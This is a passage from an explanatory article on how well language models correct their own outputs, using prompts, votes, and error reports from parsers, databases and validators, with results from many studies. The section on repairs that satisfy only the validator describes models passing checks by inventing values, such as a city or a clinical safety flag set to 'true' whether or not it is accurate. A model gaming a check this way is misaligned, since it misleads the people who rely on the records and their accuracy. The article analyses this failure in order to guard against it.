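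| Checking prompt | Photographs | Science questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, version 1 | 47.2% | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Direct, version 3 | 52.4% | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| Direct, version 4 | 52.1% | 81.9% | 57.0% |
| One self-written question | 51.7% | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Three self-written questions | 50.2% | 80.6% | 51.4% |

Changing only the checking prompt changed accuracy on photographs by five points, and the best prompt for photographs was not the best for tables. Results got worse on all three sets when the model wrote more of its own questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these questions carry over the model's original uncertainty and add new chances for error.

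Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to revise the same first answers to questions about a text. Average accuracy fell with all five, and least with a neutral request. Stronger encouragement to switch answers increased the number of right answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers made right. The geometry study tested only one wording, so its small loss doesn't rule out a gain with a different wording.

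A check can also seem to work because its prompt contains information that the first prompt left out. Huang and colleagues found this when they reran an earlier experiment in which the model had to write text that included a given set of concepts. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt instead, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it. If the lamp shop's checking prompt is the only one that asks for items in the singular, the shop should move that rule to the first prompt.

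### Votes and choices between several answers

A vote over several answers works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so the model doesn't have to recognise a mistake. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of arithmetic problems with one answer, 82.5 percent with a vote over three and 88.2 percent with a vote over nine. When copies of the model debated their answers, also with nine responses in total, they solved only 83.0 percent.

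Voting helps less when the model repeats the same mistake. If each answer had an independent 76.7 percent chance of being right, at least two out of three would be right 86 percent of the time, more than the 82.5 percent that GPT-3.5 achieved. If the model reads "3 May" as a quantity in most of its attempts, the majority answer will wrongly list three lamps.

Voting is also awkward for long outputs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. A model can instead compare the candidates and choose one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Across the pooled attempts of many agents, 98.9 percent of the tasks had at least one success, so the difficulty was in finding it. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the successful attempt to a failed one in 73.1 percent of pairs with coarse scores and in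 77.5 percent with finer ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. This is an easier setting than a pure self-check, because Gemini was judging other models' work and the record of an agent's attempt normally includes the computer's responses to its commands.

### Data extraction and database queries

The best evidence for self-checks in structured output comes from medical records. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023) split the extraction and its checks across several prompts, which raised the F1 score by an average of 0.056 across models and tasks. GPT-4's score rose by more than 0.3 for extracting medication status and by more than 0.1 for listing clinical trial arms, the groups that receive different treatments.

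When the researchers joined all the steps into one long prompt, the score was slightly lower than with a plain request for extraction. The benefit therefore depended on separate passes, and an instruction to verify before answering, like the one in the geometry study, may not provide the same benefit. Extraction also suits a second pass because the model can compare each item with the source text and add any it missed. The F1 gains don't distinguish better values from more readable output. A gain as large as 0.3 suggests that something was badly wrong with the first answers.

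The later work on medical reports by Spaanderman and colleagues offers some support for votes, but more for splitting up the task.

The evidence from database queries is weaker. An early system, DIN-SQL, asked the model to fix its own queries using only a prompt. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DCMM-SQL*, considered this impractical and added error messages from the database. In their system, a model first lists the errors it sees in a query and suggests changes, then rewrites the query. The system uses the database's messages to repair syntax only after this review, because the review can introduce new syntax errors and make a valid query invalid.

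Removing the whole correction step lowered the share of queries with the right result from 72.69 to 71.51 percent. That is about 18 queries if the test set had its usual 1,534 questions. The database's messages may account for some or all of that difference. In the Memo-SQL experiments, a correction step without examples had almost no effect.

### Models that already check their work

Reasoning models often correct themselves before they answer. Tsui's analysis of training data suggests that they need less prompting to do this because they have seen many examples of it. Their first answers also tend to be right more often, so a further check has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could make wrong.

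Similarly, Tie and colleagues found that self-correction brought only marginal gains for most of the reasoning models they tested and took considerably more time. QwQ-32B was an exception and improved on most tasks. It had started from some very low scores, such as 19.9 percent on code, so readability may again have contributed. Stav and colleagues also saw smaller gains in a stronger model. Gemini Pro improved from 80.9 to 82.3 percent on open-ended reasoning questions, while DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3 to 47.0 percent.

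In Zhang's tests of the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, revision made the model slightly less accurate in arithmetic and more accurate on questions about cause and effect. In arithmetic, where 92.5 percent of its first answers were right, revision corrected 27 answers and made 31 right ones wrong. On cause and effect, where 64 percent were right at first, it corrected 213 and made 49 wrong. In the arithmetic test, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about half of the model's first attempts at reasoning. If the same limit applied to the cause-and-effect test, the second pass may have helped partly by giving the model more tokens for reasoning.

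Telling a reasoning model to check its work is therefore mostly redundant when the model has enough tokens and already does well on the task. A separate second pass can still help on harder tasks, but before relying on it, developers should count the correct outputs it breaks as well as the errors it fixes.

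## Returning errors from a parser, validator or program to the model

In *validator feedback*, an outside program checks the output instead of the model checking its own work. The program can be a parser, schema checker, database, simulator or prover. If the output fails, the software sends the model the error report with a prompt to try again.

The error report gives the model new information, even if only that this record failed. Output that passes the check is never sent back, so the second pass can't break correct outputs as long as the validator rejects only wrong ones.

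### The loop on the lamp order

Take the message "please send two lamps to Oslo by 3 May" again. With a limit of three attempts, the loop might go like this:

1. *Generate.* The model writes a record with the item "lamps" and the quantity "two".
2. *Validate.* The validator rejects the record because the quantity has to be a whole number.
3. *Return the error.* The software sends the model the original request, the rejected record and the error.
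4. *Retry.* The model changes the quantity to 2. The record now fits the schema, but the shop's stock check rejects "lamps", so the software returns a second error.
5. *Stop.* The third record has the item "lamp" and passes both checks. If it had failed, the software would have passed the message to a clerk.

The second error might look like this in the prompt:

```text
Your last record failed a check:
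{"item": "lamps", "quantity": 2, "city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-05-03"}
Error at "item": "lamps" is not in stock.
Items in stock: chair, desk, lamp
Correct the record and reply with the record and nothing else.
```

The model could have avoided the first error by following the schema in its prompt more closely. But the prompt didn't include the stock list, so a self-check could not have revealed which name the shop uses.

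Some libraries include this loop. *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) describes the one in Spring AI, a framework for building Java software on language models. The `validateSchema()` setting checks each response against the schema, adds any error to the prompt and calls the model again, with up to three attempts by default. Developers can combine it with the model provider's own schema enforcement. Tzolov gives no figures for how often a retry succeeds.

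There are sensible stopping rules besides a limit on attempts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, recommends stopping when the model repeats itself and handing the case to a person or a stronger model. It also warns against resending the same prompt at temperature 0, since the model will give the same reply.

Software can fix some errors without calling the model. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026), a program removes code fences by rule and sends the model only errors in the values, with the expected units and range. One such error is a misplaced decimal point that puts a number outside the allowed range. Verma found that code fences often hide a second fault, so removing them first can also save a retry.

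### Circuits before and after repair

Hedayati Pirouzan measured what such a loop adds, using 45 of the 150 circuit requests. The software saved each of gpt-4o-mini's circuits just before the repair stage and again after it. Both versions came from the same first draft, so differences between drafts couldn't affect the comparison.

| Check | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
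| Structural check | 18 of 45 | 38 |
| Runs in ngspice | 35 | 41 |
| Has the requested components | 30 | 32 |

Nearly all the improvement was on the structural check, whose errors the loop returned to the model. Twenty more circuits passed that check, but only two more had the right components. After repair, seven circuits that had failed in the simulator ran, and one that had run failed. If repair made no difference to whether circuits run, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 7 percent of the time.

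The circuit that stopped running was a microcontroller reading a temperature sensor. The structural check rejected it because one of its nodes had only one pin. The model added a resistor, which gave the node a second pin, and the check passed. But the new circuit short-circuited the part that represents the sensor, and ngspice would not run it. Returning errors to the model in a loop can therefore break output that another program would have accepted.

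Circuits also often failed the structural check even after repair. Of the 150 circuits in the full set, 67 went to the repair stage, and 44 of those passed the check afterwards. With the stronger model, only 3 of 150 needed repair.

### Queries that run and return the wrong rows

Database queries show the same gap between validity and correctness on a larger scale. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) used BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 questions about 11 databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as a reference query. When a draft query didn't run, the model received the database's error message and could try to repair the query up to twice.

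| Model | Drafts sent for repair | Final queries that don't run | Correct after repair | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 283 | 175 | 35 | 2.28 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 144 | 55 | 24 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 114 | 24 | 26 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 392 | 201 | 57 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 | 17 | 21 | 1.37 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 622 | 377 | 68 | 4.43 |

Repairs added between 1.24 and 3.72 points across all the Qwen and Llama runs, including some in which software first removed tables that seemed irrelevant. The older CodeLlama models gained up to 4.43 points because so many of their drafts failed.

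For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 116 queries didn't run without the loop and 24 didn't run with it, but accuracy rose by only 1.69 points, or 26 questions out of 1,534. The run with the loop started with 114 failing drafts. If the 24 queries that still didn't run were all among these, 90 drafts ran after repair. Only 26 of those 90 were correct, so about 64, or 71 percent, returned the wrong rows.

A message about a missing column, for instance, identifies the column that doesn't exist but not the one the question is about. The repair prompt left out the background information that BIRD supplies with its questions, which may have made this worse.

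After the loop, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still had 672 wrong answers, and 640 of them came from queries that ran. More retries couldn't have helped with those, because the database reports no error when, for example, a query joins the wrong table but still returns rows. In *LitE-SQL*, Piao, Lee and Park (2025) trained small models to use error messages and ran into the same limit.

The loop raised the average number of tokens per question by only 12 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 421 to 472.

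Beskorovainyi counted the repairs within a single run, which is more reliable than comparing a run with the loop to one without it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy differed by 3.91 points between two such runs, but repairs accounted for only 2.28 points. Much of the rest came from queries that the loop didn't act on, which the model happened to answer differently in the second run.

### What to put in the error report

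A precise error report can still help very little. Akhond and colleagues asked each model to repair the first two wrong invariants it wrote for each of 210 loops, or 420 per model. When the prompt gave only the prover's error, which names the condition that failed, GPT-4o repaired 6 percent and Mistral-large 4 percent. Adding the variable values for which the condition failed raised these rates to 16 and 7 percent. GPT-4o's gain is more than four standard errors, so the values almost certainly helped it.

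Some of the successful repairs only deleted a stray word, such as "code", that had broken the syntax. The researchers didn't test asking for a new invariant without showing the model an error, so some repairs may have succeeded by luck on a new attempt.

A counterexample gives the model little guidance because it shows only one case where an invariant fails, and the invariant has to hold in every case. In one of the failures, an invariant did not hold for n = −1. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it held for −1, but it then failed for −2. The next version held for −2 but failed in another case, and eventually the model wrote its first invariant again.

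Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested which parts of an error report matter. They generated 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model had to write a plan of up to four commands in JSON, and a game counted as solved if the plan won it. The model was allowed four calls per game, including the first.

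In one game, the plan was "go east", "open chest", "take spork". The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. (The software counts from 0 and calls this command 1.) The four kinds of report differed as follows:

| Error report | Content | Solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Command 1 is not allowed | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
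| Location and value, in JSON | The position and text of the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| With alternatives, in prose | The same, plus up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point | 35 | 29 |
| With alternatives, in JSON | The same again, plus a label for the type of error | 36 | 29 |

The list of alternatives accounted for nearly all the difference. The location and value by themselves added little, probably because the model already had them from the command's number in the plain error and the rejected plan in every retry prompt.

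The format of the report mattered much less. When the reports included alternatives, prose and JSON led to almost the same number of solved games, though a test of 50 games can't rule out a difference of about ten percentage points. The JSON version used fewer calls, 130 against 147 for Qwen and 149 against 161 for Llama.

Ray and Goyal also varied the number of calls on 15 of the games:

| Games solved, out of 15 | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls | 8 calls |
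|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain error | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen, with alternatives | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama, plain error | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, with alternatives | 5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Extra calls did not help when the model received the plain error. When it received alternatives, most of the gain came within four calls. These runs used temperature 0, where repetition is most likely, but the plain error also did far worse than alternatives when Qwen ran at temperature 0.3.

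Few validators can give this much help. In the spork game, the list included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model won by using it. The shop's stock check can likewise list the items in stock, but a schema check can't list the right quantities because the schema allows any whole number from 1 up.

Even with the alternatives, valid plans did not always win. With the prose version, only 2 of Qwen's 50 games ended on a rejected command, compared with 35 with the plain error. Qwen still failed to solve 15 games, 13 of them with commands that the game accepted.

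Results from programming fit this pattern. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models used error messages to repair short Python programs. They repaired about 77 percent of programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66 percent of those with a syntax error, but only about 45 percent of those that ran and gave a wrong result. A name error identifies the word to change, whereas a failed test may show only that something is wrong.

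### Repairs that satisfy only the validator

The main objection to these loops is that the model can make its output pass the check without making it right. An error such as "city is missing" can lead the model to invent a city, as constrained decoding can. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a loop for clinical records in which the validator reports an error if the model writes "false" for certain safety flags. The repair prompt includes an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy, but the model can pass the check by changing the value to "true", whether or not that is accurate.

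Even a genuine attempt at repair can go wrong, because there may be several ways to satisfy a schema. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) gives an example from a data model of a building, in which a connection between two pieces of equipment is missing. Adding a direct link satisfies the schema, but in the real building the path runs through an airflow regulator, so the correct repair is larger. Choosing that repair requires evidence that is in neither the schema nor the faulty data.

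Developers can respond by improving the validator. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) does this for programs that analyse maps. Its validator checks that a program runs and that it obeys rules of geography. For example, travel times can't be negative, and walking distances have to follow the street network. One program had to find footpaths that cross the land around rivers and lakes. It ran and produced a file, but it never tested whether any shapes intersected. The validator reported this, and the model fixed the program in one round.

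Across 7,079 tasks, the share of programs that ran and obeyed all the rules rose from 47.6 to 77.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and from 57.7 to 81.5 percent for Kimi-K2.5. The gain can't be attributed to repair alone, because the first prompt in the improved system also listed the rules. A bigger problem is that the same validator guided the repairs and scored the results. Xiao and colleagues call the measure "spatial correctness", but they didn't compare the outputs with reference solutions, so a program could obey every rule and still give a wrong answer.

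For this reason, *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that researchers report which tests they held back until after the repair. In Ray and Goyal's small programming test, for example, Qwen wrote 15 programs, and the loop's validator ran one test on each. All 15 passed, so the loop never asked for a repair, but the full set of tests then showed that one program was wrong.

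Another response is to restrict repairs. *PEARL* (2026), a system that turns scientific reasoning into graphs, fixes simple structural faults by rule. If a graph could pass the check only with an inference that the evidence doesn't support, the system records a failure. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), a specialist lists the permitted edits, such as changing a value or adding a required object, and a program checks each edit the model proposes before applying it.

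The shop could let the model change how a value is written but not add a city, and could send orders without a city to a clerk. Fewer records would pass, but the failures would be visible. Strict limits can block good repairs, though. A ban on new components would have kept the model from adding the resistor that broke the sensor circuit, but it would have prevented any repair that needed a missing part.

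### Repairing or starting again

When repair improves the results, the reason may be the second attempt rather than the error report, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance. A developer can also get more attempts without showing the model the error, by rerunning the original prompt until an output passes the validator.

Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared the two approaches on 378 short Python tasks. If a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts at a temperature of 0.8. It received either the original prompt alone, or that prompt plus one of three additions: the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the test output, or both of these with an instruction to diagnose the fault first. These are the shares of tasks solved:

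| Qwen2.5-Coder | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | With notice | With test output | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

With the smallest model, returning the test output scored 12.2 points higher than the first attempt but 6.1 points lower than a fresh attempt. The test output had no measurable benefit over the bare notice, even though it included the expected result. Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens with all three models.

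Yuvraj Verma attributes this to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started from scratch. Staying close to a bad program does more harm than staying close to a nearly correct one, which would explain why the weaker models lost the most. *Dr. Boot* (2025) also found, on a similar set of tasks, that repair rarely beat sampling twice as many programs, even with models trained to repair.

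Stronger models may do better with the error. In Arimbur's tests on 164 programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8 percent with up to four repairs and 79.9 percent with five fresh attempts. For three larger models, repair did as well or better:

| Model | Up to four repairs | Five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

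The two leads are about six and four problems, and the temperature also differed (0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh attempts), so this is weak evidence that error messages beat fresh attempts. Repair also used fewer tokens, about half as many for Llama 3.3 70B, but it stopped at the first success, while the software seems to have generated all five fresh attempts even when the first one passed. In Yuvraj Verma's comparison, both methods stopped at the first success, and fresh attempts were cheaper.

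Neither study tested JSON records, where anchoring may be an advantage because a record with one bad field needs only a small change, while a program built on the wrong idea needs a new approach. Suppose a record has 20 fields and the model has a 95 percent chance of making each one valid. If the errors are independent, a fresh attempt gets all 20 right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A repair that keeps the 19 good fields and rewrites the bad one succeeds 95 percent of the time.

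Starting again also does not fix a mistake the model makes every time, such as the code fences Claude Haiku 4.5 kept adding in the Pydantic study.
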